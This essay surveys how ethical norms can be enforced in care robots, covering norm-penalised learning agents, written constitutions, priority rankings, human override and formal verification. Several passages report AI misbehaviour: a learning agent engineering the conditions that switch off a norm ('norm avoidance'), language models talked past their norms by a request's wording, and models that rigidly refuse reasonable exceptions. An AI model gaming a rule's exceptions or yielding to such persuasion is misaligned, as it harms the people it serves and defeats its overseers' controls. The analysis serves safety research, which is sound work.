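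Their 2026 method trains neural networks and no longer uses the theorem prover. It describes each violation in temporal logic and turns the description into a small automaton that tracks how close the agent is to breaking the norm. The network receives the automaton's state as well as the game's, so it can learn norms with deadlines, which the earlier logic couldn't express.

To choose the penalties, a program tries 100 combinations, trains agents with each and scores the results:

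ζ = (average score ÷ highest possible score) + Σ b^(rank of norm i) × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if the agent never breaks norm i and 0 if it breaks it as often as possible. A very large b reproduces a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10, so a big improvement in compliance with a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a slight decline for a higher-ranked one. At the larger values they examined, compliance with the higher-ranked norm improved little and compliance with the lower-ranked one fell sharply.

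Choosing b is an ethical decision, although it looks like a technical setting. If avoiding collisions has rank 2 and completing a trip earns the full score, then with b at 10 the formula favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100, a limit that is far too high. With b at 1,000, the limit is one trip in a million.

Agents without norms ate about 3.7 of the four ghosts available per game. After training to follow the vegan norm with one learning algorithm, DQN, the agent ate an average of 0.009 per game and won 93% of its games. Its average score fell from 1,490 to 869, mostly because it gave up the points for eating ghosts.

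Conflicting norms were harder to follow. The researchers added a higher-ranked obligation to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, so the best agent would eat exactly one. An agent trained with the PPO algorithm missed the deadline in 3.6% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts on average. An agent trained with DQN missed it in 41% and won only 18% of its games. Both agents had the same written norms, so no one could have predicted from them which agent would comply. Agents that learned from images of the game instead of ready-made facts also failed on the conflicting norms.

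### Learning to switch a norm off

The rules for room 12 contain an exception that a learning robot could exploit. After a thud, the robot may open the door if nobody answers and no nurse can arrive within two minutes. If its training rewards it for delivering water, it could learn to wait until the nurses are at the far end of the building, bump the door frame, and ask very quietly whether everything is all right. It would then open the door without breaking any rule as written.

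A learning agent may be able to avoid a norm by influencing the facts that determine whether the norm applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. People do it too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside. Alcaraz noticed the problem while testing π-NoCCHIO, a system in which advisers supervise a learning agent. The advisers represent people and organisations with an interest in the agent's behaviour. They put forward arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation, some of which defeat others, and a reasoning program works out whether the norm still applies. The agent then learns from the program's decision, which it can influence if it can influence the facts behind the arguments.

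An earlier experiment by Neufeld and colleagues may have produced a mild case. In one version of the vegan game, a first violation lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game. The agent broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts, each a violation, under the ordinary ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards taught it to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost. However, some of the extra ghosts were eaten when the ban no longer applied, and the rise from 43 violations to 55 could be chance.

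Alcaraz gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that may not eat ghosts unless it is next to the orange one, when it may eat in self-defence. Eating still earns points, so the agent benefits from seeking out the orange ghost. The proposed remedy treats eating a ghost under the exception as non-compliance with the norm, but not as a violation. The agent learns to predict both non-compliance and violations, and how likely each action is to switch the norm off. It counts as responsible for this if another available action would have made switching the norm off less likely.

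The simplest version then ranks the agent's aims in this order: avoid violations, avoid non-compliance that the agent is responsible for, and earn points. A Pac-Man that approaches the orange ghost on purpose is responsible, so it gains nothing by eating the ghost. If the ghost corners Pac-Man, Pac-Man has no better option and may eat it.

Alcaraz finds this enough for basic cases. It fails if something else has switched the norm off and the agent could still reach its goal while fully complying, because the agent then takes whichever route brings more reward. A second version adds a preference for complying even when the norm is off. A third lets the agent use a permission it gained while pursuing a legitimate goal, like someone who adopted a dog for company and now walks it. Both need a person to label the agent's goals.

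The test environments are small and deterministic, so an agent can learn exactly what its actions lead to. A care robot would have to learn that asking more loudly makes an answer more likely. Until it had learned this, it would not count as responsible under this method for getting no answer.

### Written constitutions for robot models

Robots that run on language models can also receive their norms as ordinary sentences. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT, from 2024, a language model had a written constitution in its prompt when it proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. It then checked its proposals against the same rules, so the norms both shaped and filtered them, as in the Pac-Man experiments. The rules included a version of Asimov's first law and practical limits, such as not handling sharp objects.

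In 2025, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Their ASIMOV benchmark uses real scenes and hospital injury reports to test whether a model recognises undesirable robot behaviour. They also had models write constitutions, or sets of rules, and amend them when a rule was too blunt. With the best of these constitutions, agreement with human judgements reached 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or with none. An extended version of the benchmark with video followed later that year.

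These tests measure only judgement. A model may correctly answer that a robot shouldn't squeeze a frail person's arm, but the policy that moves the gripper may never receive that answer. A constitution in a prompt is easy to read and edit, but it doesn't determine what the model will do, and about one judgement in six still differed from people's.

### When the staff change a rule

The two uses of Neufeld's norm base differ most when rules change, as they often do in care homes. In the larger maze, Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. Without retraining, the supervised agent ate an average of 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones.

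The agent that learned from penalties had to train again, and its behaviour still didn't change. Its inputs included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour, so it couldn't learn a rule that depended on colour. After Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two ghosts, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and still ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. A care home that wanted its robot to treat residents with dementia differently could face the same problem if the robot's policy had no input identifying them.

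Mistakes are also harder to trace in a trained agent. The supervisor can save a report of each violation, recording the situation and the rules involved. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues used such reports to find the places where Pac-Man got trapped and wrote a rule to steer it away from them. A trained agent retains only numbers, which reflect how likely an action is to lead to a violation but not which norm it would break. Neufeld suggests running the prover again after each violation. This identifies the broken rule but not why the agent learned to break it.

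Using both methods together gave the most wins in the small maze and the fewest violations in the larger one, but in both mazes the agent had trained on the same norms that the supervisor enforced. If the care home edits the filter months before the manufacturer retrains the policy, the robot will be in the same position as the Pac-Man that couldn't touch the power pellets. Until it is retrained, its policy will keep choosing actions that the filter now blocks, and the robot may end up standing in the corridor with the water.

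## Exceptions that no rule foresaw

Suppose water spreads into the corridor from under the door of room 12. The resident may have fainted with the bath running. There has been no thud and the robot has asked no question, so the rules about thuds and unanswered questions don't apply. The rule about closed rooms does, and it keeps the robot outside because nobody has consented to its entry. The care home can add a rule about water later, but that would not help the robot respond to this incident.

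The case illustrates a general objection to enforcing ethics with a check that nothing can bypass:

1. Acting well sometimes requires breaking a rule.
2. Nobody can list all such cases in advance.
3. A check that the robot's reasoning cannot override applies the rule in those cases too.
4. Such a check will therefore sometimes compel the wrong act.

The objection is strongest against the most reliable enforcers. A monitor with gaps might let the robot through by accident, but the complete mediation and permanence that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted from the operating system guarantee that it stays in the corridor.

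### Duties that conflict

In *What Makes Right Acts Right*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) gives the classic case of a rule that someone should break. A man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross thinks he should prevent the accident, and explains this by a conflict between two prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act, such as keeping a promise, that makes the act right unless a weightier duty opposes it.

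Ross rejects two simpler accounts. Kant allowed no exceptions to duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth. G. E. Moore recognised only the duty to produce the most good. Ross disagrees with Moore because he himself wouldn't hesitate to keep a promise even if helping a stranger instead would do equal good.

On Ross's account, the outweighed duty doesn't disappear. If the robot opens the door and finds the resident safe in the bath, it has still intruded on her, and she is owed at least an explanation. A rule with an "unless" clause doesn't account for this, because the robot hasn't broken the rule when the exception applies.

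Most people also make exceptions. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people about rules that fit a situation badly. In the survey, 83.3% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted further along the road. Answers also depended on the size of the violation. While 59.6% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. A survey can't prove what is right, but this one suggests that most people would reject a robot that never made an exception.

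Some rules need no exceptions. It is hard to think of a good reason for a care robot to crush someone's arm, for example. The objection therefore applies to some norms much more than others, and the rule that a robot must have consent to enter a room is among those it affects most.

### Whether anyone can finish the list

In their 2015 case against autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser relied on a strong version of the claim about lists, namely that nobody can reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) reconstructs their argument, a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write such a list, so no weapon can exercise it. They support the claim by drawing on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that even under the subtlest code, "a mechanical application of the rules"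 would sometimes give an answer that seems wrong.

In 2015 it was already doubtful that a machine must lack judgement if nobody can list the principles it should follow. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine could learn from sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. Language models have since made this reply much stronger. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' answers about whether someone has broken a rule depend on the rule's purpose as well as its wording, as people's do.

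Philosophers still dispute whether a complete list of exceptions could exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists, who deny that morality rests on principles, observe that exceptions are common and that exceptions to exceptions are "not unusual". They add that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Generalists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), that morally relevant facts may be finite in number and affect one another in regular ways. Without such patterns, it would be hard to explain how experienced people judge new cases reliably.

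The objection to low-level checks doesn't depend on who wins this dispute, because even if a complete moral code exists, the care home doesn't have it. Codes that do cover everything also tend to require information that no sensor could supply. The philosopher Richard Holton proposes reading "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. This removes the exceptions, but to compute "that's it", the robot's software would have to find every overriding consideration, which is what the list was for. The single rule "Do whatever produces the most good" covers the water under the door, but has the same drawback.

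So the claim holds for any list that is short enough to write and concrete enough for a robot to apply. In The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers suggests accepting this limitation. Robots would use simple rules when there is no time to deliberate, and improve them afterwards from feedback and reflection. That should prevent a second flood from going unnoticed, but the improvement would come too late to help the resident in the first flood.

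### What a prohibition leaves open

A prohibition removes options but can't compel an act, so the harm it does depends on which options remain. A robot forbidden to go through a door can still shout through it and call a nurse. Staying out does little harm if a nurse is a minute away, but it may do a great deal if the only nurse is in another building. An enforcer that also inserts actions can do more harm, because it can make the robot do something wrong.

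The argument also leaves out how often the alternative would fail. Philosophical Disquisitions distinguishes between getting the facts wrong, judging them wrongly, and carrying out a sound decision badly. It then imagines a soldier with good moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Something similar may be true in the corridor. A fixed block will be wrong in the rare flood, but a robot that is free to decide for itself may mistake a television for a cry for help every week. An opponent of low-level enforcement therefore has to show that some other design makes fewer or milder mistakes overall.

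### Ranking instead of listing

One such design drops the list of exceptions altogether. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, write each ethical property separately, with no reference to the others, and give it a priority. Their illustrative table puts protection of life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. For an action a and a priority level Π, the program computes

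V_Π(a) = the number of properties at level Π that a violates

It compares two actions level by level from the top and selects the one with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. In the main example, an attacker asks where somebody is.

| Action | Life (100) | Truthfulness (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Violated | Satisfied |
| Give a false location | Satisfied | Violated |

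The actions already differ at level 100, so the program selects the lie without comparing them at level 50. Nobody had to write a rule that allows lying when it saves a life. The explanation can still record the lie as a violation, which is closer to Ross's view than an "unless" clause is. The result also depends on which actions the planner proposes. If these had included refusing to answer, and refusing endangered nobody, the program would have selected refusal.

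The method handles the flood well. Entering without consent violates autonomy, but staying out endangers a life, so the robot opens the door even though nobody foresaw a flood. This is a real advantage over written exceptions. However, the reasoner is so far a short C program that Drechsler and Plump demonstrate on examples, and it can go wrong in several ways.

Suppose two residents have fallen in different rooms and the robot can reach only one. Either choice leaves a life in danger, so both violate the same properties, and the program reports a tie that its ethical model doesn't settle. Drechsler and Plump suggest asking a person, adding a property or using a non-ethical criterion. Reporting the tie is better than hiding it, but each property is either violated or not, so the program would also report a tie between endangering one person and endangering ten.

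The ranks can be wrong. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of test environments for moral decisions, also puts norms in a strict order, and swapping two of them changes which one prevails in a conflict. Worse, sometimes no fixed order is right. Ross holds that keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, but not when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. No fixed ranking of the two duties gives both results. In the illustrative table, serious harm always outranks autonomy, so the robot might have to stop an unsteady resident from ever walking alone, even if she had clearly chosen the risk.

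Properties labelled "hard" take priority over all those without the label. In the table, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life is not. Drechsler and Plump give the example of a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience, and there the priority produces a sensible result. In the case of the two fallen residents, if the planner generates only "help the younger one" and "help neither", and choosing by age counts as discrimination, the program selects "help neither".

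Finally, the software can misclassify the situation. If the man asking for someone's location is a paramedic and the robot takes him for an attacker, the program will correctly derive that it should lie to him. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the description the program receives. That description also contains a hidden decision about how likely a fall must be before staying outside counts as endangering life. With a threshold of 1%, the robot opens the door after almost every silence, while with 50% it leaves many fallen residents on the floor. Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding some of the exceptions that the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

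Researchers have tried to loosen the ranking. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) considers letting the top-ranked obligation give way when the expected outcome is bad enough, but finds that the cut-off for "bad enough" then influences behaviour without appearing among the robot's reasons. It instead draws on the philosopher John Horty's logic, in which the ranking of two rules is itself a conclusion that depends on the situation. People can then read the reasons for a change of rank, though rules about ranks can also miss cases. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes that an agent lower its confidence in a moral rule in situations the rule wasn't made for, which requires the agent to recognise those situations.

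### Who may overrule the robot

Passing the hard cases to a person avoids much of this, but someone must decide which of the robot's decisions that person can reverse. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) address this question for robots that refuse commands. They want the robot to give reasons for every refusal, and they sort the grounds for refusing by whether the user may insist on the command.

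| Ground for refusing | Example | May the user insist? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | A robot with an empty battery is asked for a sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | A robot guide dog is told to cross while a car runs the red light | Yes |
| Danger to others | A nurse robot is asked for water while another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest | No |
| Danger to the machine | A robot taxi is told to drive off-road | In an emergency |
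| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | An assistant is told to send phishing emails | Yes |
| Inefficient | A cleaning robot is told to do another robot's job | In an emergency |

A user who insists must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the refusal was on ethical or legal grounds, the two sides must first have a structured dialogue.

The scheme isn't quite consistent. It lets users override a refusal that protects only themselves, yet Slavkovik and colleagues also say that the operator should have no choice in the guide-dog example. The row on unethical commands is harder to accept. They say that users should never override a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders can't consent to the risk. But the people who receive the phishing emails and the resident behind the door haven't consented either. Accepting liability settles who pays afterwards,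 but the resident has still lost her privacy.

In the flooded corridor, the nurse would be lifting a prohibition rather than insisting on a command, but the same principle seems right. The nurse's permission should count because the care home has a duty to protect the resident and the nurse can judge whether this is an emergency. It shouldn't count merely because the nurse outranks the robot.

### Reasoning past a norm

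When no person is available, the robot could decide for itself under strict conditions. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) implements this in simulated townspeople controlled by language models. Before an agent breaks a traffic rule, the model scores the violation's legitimacy from 1 to 100, based on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether any lawful action would achieve the same. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey the rule, however convenient the violation is or however many others are committing it. In a fire, agents crossed against a red light to escape but didn't take an unattended bicycle, and they obeyed the light again once the fire was over. Without the legitimacy test, they made the same kinds of mistake as ordinary agents.

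These conditions would let the robot open the door of room 12 only far enough to look inside. But the "hard gate" is an instruction in a prompt. The same language model assigns the score, compares it with the threshold and reports the result, and nothing outside the model enforces the instruction. The threshold also depends on the agent's personality and is lower for risk-takers, which suits a simulation of people better than a care home.

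The main counter-argument is that a robot that can reason its way past a norm can do so wrongly, or be talked into it. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that language models are especially open to such persuasion because their training gives them separate dispositions, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, without a reliable way to weigh one against the other. When two of them conflict, the wording of the request largely determines which prevails. People fall for similar tricks when they are hurried or upset, but they can also step back and ask what is at stake. Models that reason step by step did only somewhat better. Their written reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but they still answered the request.

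Millière tested early reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, and newer models may well resist the same attacks. Tests of how models handle exceptions show errors in both directions. DiSorbo and colleagues found models from 2024 and 2025 far too rigid. Most refused to take back a shirt that had arrived torn, because the policy required returns to be in their original condition, whereas 72.7% of people would have accepted it. Telling a model to apply an ethical theory barely helped, but training it on people's explanations of their decisions was effective, even in new kinds of situation.

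The policy in those scenarios contained no exceptions. When a policy does contain exceptions, models can be too quick to use them. *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that models commonly apply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition, and overlook the context that rules it out. *ContextAdapt* (2026) found fewer errors. Models invoked an invalid exception in 1.3% of the relevant responses and missed a valid one in 3.5%. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a rule by itself with their verdicts on the same rule in a full set. Depending on the model, the verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of rules, and models tended to be more lenient with the full set. A model could therefore apply a ban on entering without consent more leniently when the care home adds fifty other rules to the prompt.

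A low average error rate gives limited protection against someone who is trying to get in. An impostor in the corridor can tell the robot what the resident's real son would say in an emergency, that his mother has collapsed and there is no time to fetch anyone. If the robot refuses, the impostor can come back with a better story, and he needs to succeed only once. A fixed block would stop him every time, but it would also stop the real son.

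### The closed door under five designs

The thud in room 12, followed by 30 seconds of silence, separates the designs more clearly than any definition.

| Design | What the robot does | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed block | Stays outside, whatever it has heard | A resident lies on the floor while the robot could have reached her |
| Written exception | Alerts a nurse, and opens the door if none can come within two minutes | It stays outside in an emergency that nobody listed, such as the flood |
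| Ranking | Opens the door if the silence counts as danger to life | A badly set threshold makes it intrude constantly or hardly ever help |
| Learned policy | Whatever its training favoured in similar situations | It opens the door for the wrong reason, and nobody can tell in advance |
| Call to a human | Waits for a nurse to decide | Nobody answers, or a nurse with forty requests a day approves them unread |

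The right response is probably to call the nurse at once and open the door only if help is far away. The written exception produces this response because it was written with this case in mind. A learned policy might do the same, and might also handle the flood, but it could equally have learned to cause the silence that permits it to enter, which is the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. Calling a human works for the thud, the flood and the man in the corridor, if someone answers.

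How much depends on the nurse becomes clearer with numbers, all of them invented. Let p be the probability that the resident has fallen. Opening the door on a resident who is fine costs 10, and a needless trip for the nurse costs 1. If she has fallen, waiting outside for the nurse costs W, which is 5 by day and 40 at night, when the nurse is far away. Leaving without telling anyone costs 100. Opening the door on a resident who has fallen adds no cost. The expected costs are:

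- Leave: 100p
- Call the nurse and wait: Wp + (1 − p)
- Open the door: 10(1 − p)

With p at 30%, they come to:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 30 | 30 |
| Call and wait | 2.2 | 12.7 |
| Open the door | 7 | 7 |

The robot should call and wait by day, and open the door at night. In general, opening is better than calling when p is above 9/(9 + W), which is 64% by day and 18% at night. A fixed block that still lets the robot call the nurse therefore does little harm by day but a lot at night.

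Using the same numbers, suppose the robot opens the door whenever it is 90% sure of a fall. If that confidence is justified, opening is 3.6 better than calling by day and 35.1 better at night. If someone has talked the robot into that confidence and the true probability is 5%, opening is 8.3 worse by day and 6.6 worse at night. The override is therefore worth having only if the robot's confidence is justified at least about 70% of the time by day, or about 16% of the time at night.

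The 10 for an intrusion is the least certain figure, and the resident is the best person to set it. If she would hate to be found undressed and sets it at 50, the night-time threshold rises from 18% to 55%. The staff can ask her when she moves in.

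## What can be proved about each design

A care home can record that a resident would hate to be found undressed, but it will also want some assurance that the robot acts on the record. If a manufacturer claims to have proved that its robot respects consent, the claim could mean four quite different things:

- Complete mediation: no command reaches the motors without passing the check.
- Correct implementation: the check reaches the verdict that its rules require.
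- Consistent rules: the robot never meets a situation in which it can't obey all its rules.
- Ethical conduct: the robot treats people as it should.

No design comes with a proof of ethical conduct, because a proof connects one formal description with another. People have to judge by other means whether those descriptions fit a real resident behind a real door. For example, if a robot's only rule were to enter every closed room, its check could always run, work perfectly and never contradict itself, and the robot would still intrude on everyone. The designs differ in what can be proved about those three properties of the check.

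| Design | Complete mediation | Correct implementation | Consistent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control in a verified kernel | Provable, if the designer sets the permissions correctly | Provable | Hardly an issue for a list of permissions |
| Monitor on ROS 2 messages | Only if access control closes every other route | Provable for small generated monitors | Software can check |
| Governor that ranks plans | Only with access control underneath | Provable for the part that chooses | A strict ranking can't contradict itself, but it can tie |
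| Written rules with exceptions | Only with access control underneath | Mostly tests so far | Software can check |
| Trained policy | There is no separate check | Trials only | Only for the written norms behind the training |

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4, the kernel that partly inspired Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, is a microkernel, so it stays very small by leaving device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. A chain of computer-checked proofs shows that the kernel's specification has certain security properties and that the C code behaves exactly as the specification requires. On some processors, a further proof in the chain shows that the machine code does what the C code does.

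For a robot, the most useful of these properties is integrity, which means that no program can change data without authorisation. If a designer isolates the motor driver and lets only the ethical checker send it commands, no other program on that kernel can command the motors, whatever its code does. Nobody has to inspect the empathy module COLT, or trust its makers, to know that its plans must go through the checker.

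The kernel can enforce a few norms by itself. Its confidentiality property stops one program from learning another's information without permission, so a designer could keep bedroom video away from the program that connects to the internet. However, the proof does not cover timing, and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long another program takes.

All of this depends on how the system is set up. If someone also gives the navigation software access to the motor driver, the kernel will correctly let its commands through. For some configurations, seL4 has a tool that provably sets up the system at startup to match a written description of the permissions, but someone still has to write that description correctly.

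The verified code in seL4 is about 10,000 lines long, and the project reports no functional defect in it since the proof was finished in 2009. Developers found defects in the unverified parts, including support for multiple processor cores and for virtual machines on Intel chips. A robot's designer might well want both features. ROS 2 usually runs on Linux, and an obvious way to keep Linux is to run it in a virtual machine on seL4.

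seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it, which excludes the thieves who put a stolen robot on a workbench. It also assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. Devices that write directly into memory are a bigger worry for a robot, since cameras and network cards commonly do this. A misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel, so the drivers for such devices need verification too.

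### Why the ethical reasoner should stay outside

The ethical reasoner would gain the same protection inside the kernel only if someone verified it to the same standard as the rest of the kernel. The protection comes from the kernel's proof, which no longer holds once unverified code is added. A bug in a program outside the kernel can damage only what that program may access, but the same bug inside could overwrite anything, including the access control that made the check unavoidable.

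A reasoner is also harder to verify than a message-passing routine. Engineers can specify exactly what the routine should do when one program sends data to another. They can also specify that a theorem prover derives only what follows from its rules, which is demanding but possible. That specification doesn't cover whether the rules are good, or whether a statement such as "the resident has consented" is true.

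Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that more expressive formal languages take more computation to reason in. A kernel has to respond promptly to every program on the machine, so it can't wait for a prover that may never finish. The fast defeasible logic in Neufeld's experiments would be more realistic, but it can't express "every patient" or "some room".

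Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention in a footnote that a large untrusted prover can be combined with a small trusted checker. This approach has a good record, including in the proofs of seL4. People wrote those proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant designed to keep the part that everyone must trust as small as possible, and a separate small tool can check them again. Language models are starting to write proofs too, and can now prove a large share of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. The labour of verification is therefore becoming a weaker objection than it was in 2015, but the lack of a specification of good conduct is still just as much of a problem.

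### Checking an agent that ranks its plans

A kernel proof shows which program may command the motors. To prove properties of the robot's choices, Louise Dennis and her collaborators apply model checking to the program that makes them. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes such a program for an unmanned aircraft. It consists of beliefs, goals and plans, and normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If those run out or fail, it requests new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it may violate, and a policy ranks every concern. The program compares two plans from the gravest concern downwards and selects the one with fewer violations at the first rank where they differ.

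In one scenario another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a turn to the right, but the intruder matches the turn. The planner then returns three plans:

| Plan | Concerns it may violate, with rank (4 is gravest) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

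The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail, and it searched every resulting sequence. For each concern c, it checked a property of this form:

G(the chosen plan violates c → every untried plan violates c or a concern listed after it)

The list is ordered from the least serious concern to the most serious. All four properties held. The model had only 54 states, and each check took 21 to 25 seconds.

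The four properties that Dennis and colleagues print do not establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Suppose turning left has failed. Both remaining plans risk a collision with an aircraft, so an agent that chose the emergency landing would satisfy all four properties, even though returning to base endangers nobody on the ground. The program does prefer returning to base, and Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

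Another scenario from the same paper shows that an agent can follow its policy correctly and still act unethically. The aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into some lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the gravest concern and damage to itself as the lightest, but the printed program reverses these ranks. This must be an error in the listing, because the agent reportedly turned left. If someone ran the program as printed, with the paper's rule for comparing plans, the agent would steer towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy.

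The proof also assumes that the planner labels each plan correctly, that the designers have listed every context the aircraft can be in, and that the ordinary plans are ethical to begin with. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) suitably qualifies the result by stating that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If a care robot's planner fails to label "open the door of room 12" as a threat to privacy, the robot may open the door even though the theorem is still true.

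The method remains in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same model checker, AJPF, because it checks the actual program the agent will run. AJPF does this before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

### A correct choice and a person in the hole

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) shows that a robot's decision procedure can be verified without showing that its actions will turn out well. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt a component that predicts the result of each action and keeps only the most ethical ones. One of their checks left out the robot's surroundings, so it tested how the component acts on its predictions and not whether they are accurate. The component had to choose among four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: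 a human in a hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision or the robot in a collision. There are 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four actions together. In every case, the component selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the others.

The component also controlled a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It also proved that a human never fell in if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that its own path was clear.

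One of the humans nevertheless fell into the hole with a probability of 23/32, or about 72%. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, as close as it could safely get to its destination, which put the hole between it and that human. The component had evaluated that move correctly, since nobody was in danger yet. But it evaluates only one action at a time, so it did not keep the robot within reach of the human.

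The 72% figure is specific to a very crude grid. In the earlier physical trials that inspired the model, the robot rescued at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs. But the same problem applies in the care home, where a robot could make the right choice at every moment and still be at the wrong end of the building when someone falls.

### From 1,192 states to 1.7 million

The ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues tested on two humanoid robots is the more realistic case, because they verified the reasoning part of a system that actually ran on a robot. Software translated its Python rules into a model automatically, which removes one source of human error, although the checker still examined the translation and not the running program. They checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws:

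1. The layer never chooses a task if another one would be better at keeping the human from danger.
2. It chooses a task that falls further short of a human's order only if the alternative would put the human in more danger.
3. It chooses a task that is more dangerous for the robot only if the alternative is worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the checker was still running after a week, and Bremner and colleagues stopped it. It took so long because they had let the environment return any answers, including impossible ones, such as task A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. After they ruled out such circular rankings, the model had 1,708,076 states. All three properties held, and each took between 64 and 76 hours to check on a desktop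 computer.

Proving that the layer eventually chooses some task required the same assumption. Without it, the checker quickly found a counterexample in which no task came out best. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances and times can't produce such circular rankings. They also point to a way of turning an assumption like this into a runtime monitor, which would raise an alarm if the robot left the conditions under which the proof holds. That seems an excellent use of a monitor, since it requires no ethical judgement.

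The result covers three options, but the layer compared five in the rescue experiments. The result probably extends to five, because the layer compares options in pairs, though proving this takes an extra argument. Checking five options directly by the same method looks infeasible.

### How many clean trials a learned policy needs

A trained network has no list of plans for a model checker to explore. Researchers can prove narrow numerical facts about some networks, but nobody can write "the resident has consented" as a condition on pixels, so the relevant ethical properties can't be stated in a form that could be proved. Charisi and colleagues thought this opacity would probably make learned methods unsuitable for critical systems. That may be too strict, but the opacity does mean that the evidence has to come from many trials.

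Suppose a policy breaks a norm with probability p each time it faces a certain kind of situation, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The table converts this into waiting times for one robot that comes to 20 closed doors a day and hears one suspicious thud a month (both figures are invented).

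| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Closed doors | Suspected falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months | 250 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 410 years | 250,000 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials if none fail, or about 4,740 if one does. A thousand robots with identical software can divide the trials among them. A simulator can run them overnight, but the bound then applies to simulated residents.

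Small tests can miss rare failures. RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan that arose from 35 harmful requests on a real robot, but even if all 35 count as trials, they rule out only failure rates above about 8%. SLEEC@run.time's 750 correct answers rule out rates above 0.4%, but they test only whether it applies its own rules correctly to random conditions. Neufeld and colleagues' supervised Pac-Man ate no ghosts in its first 100 games, then ate 43 in a later test of 1,000 games.

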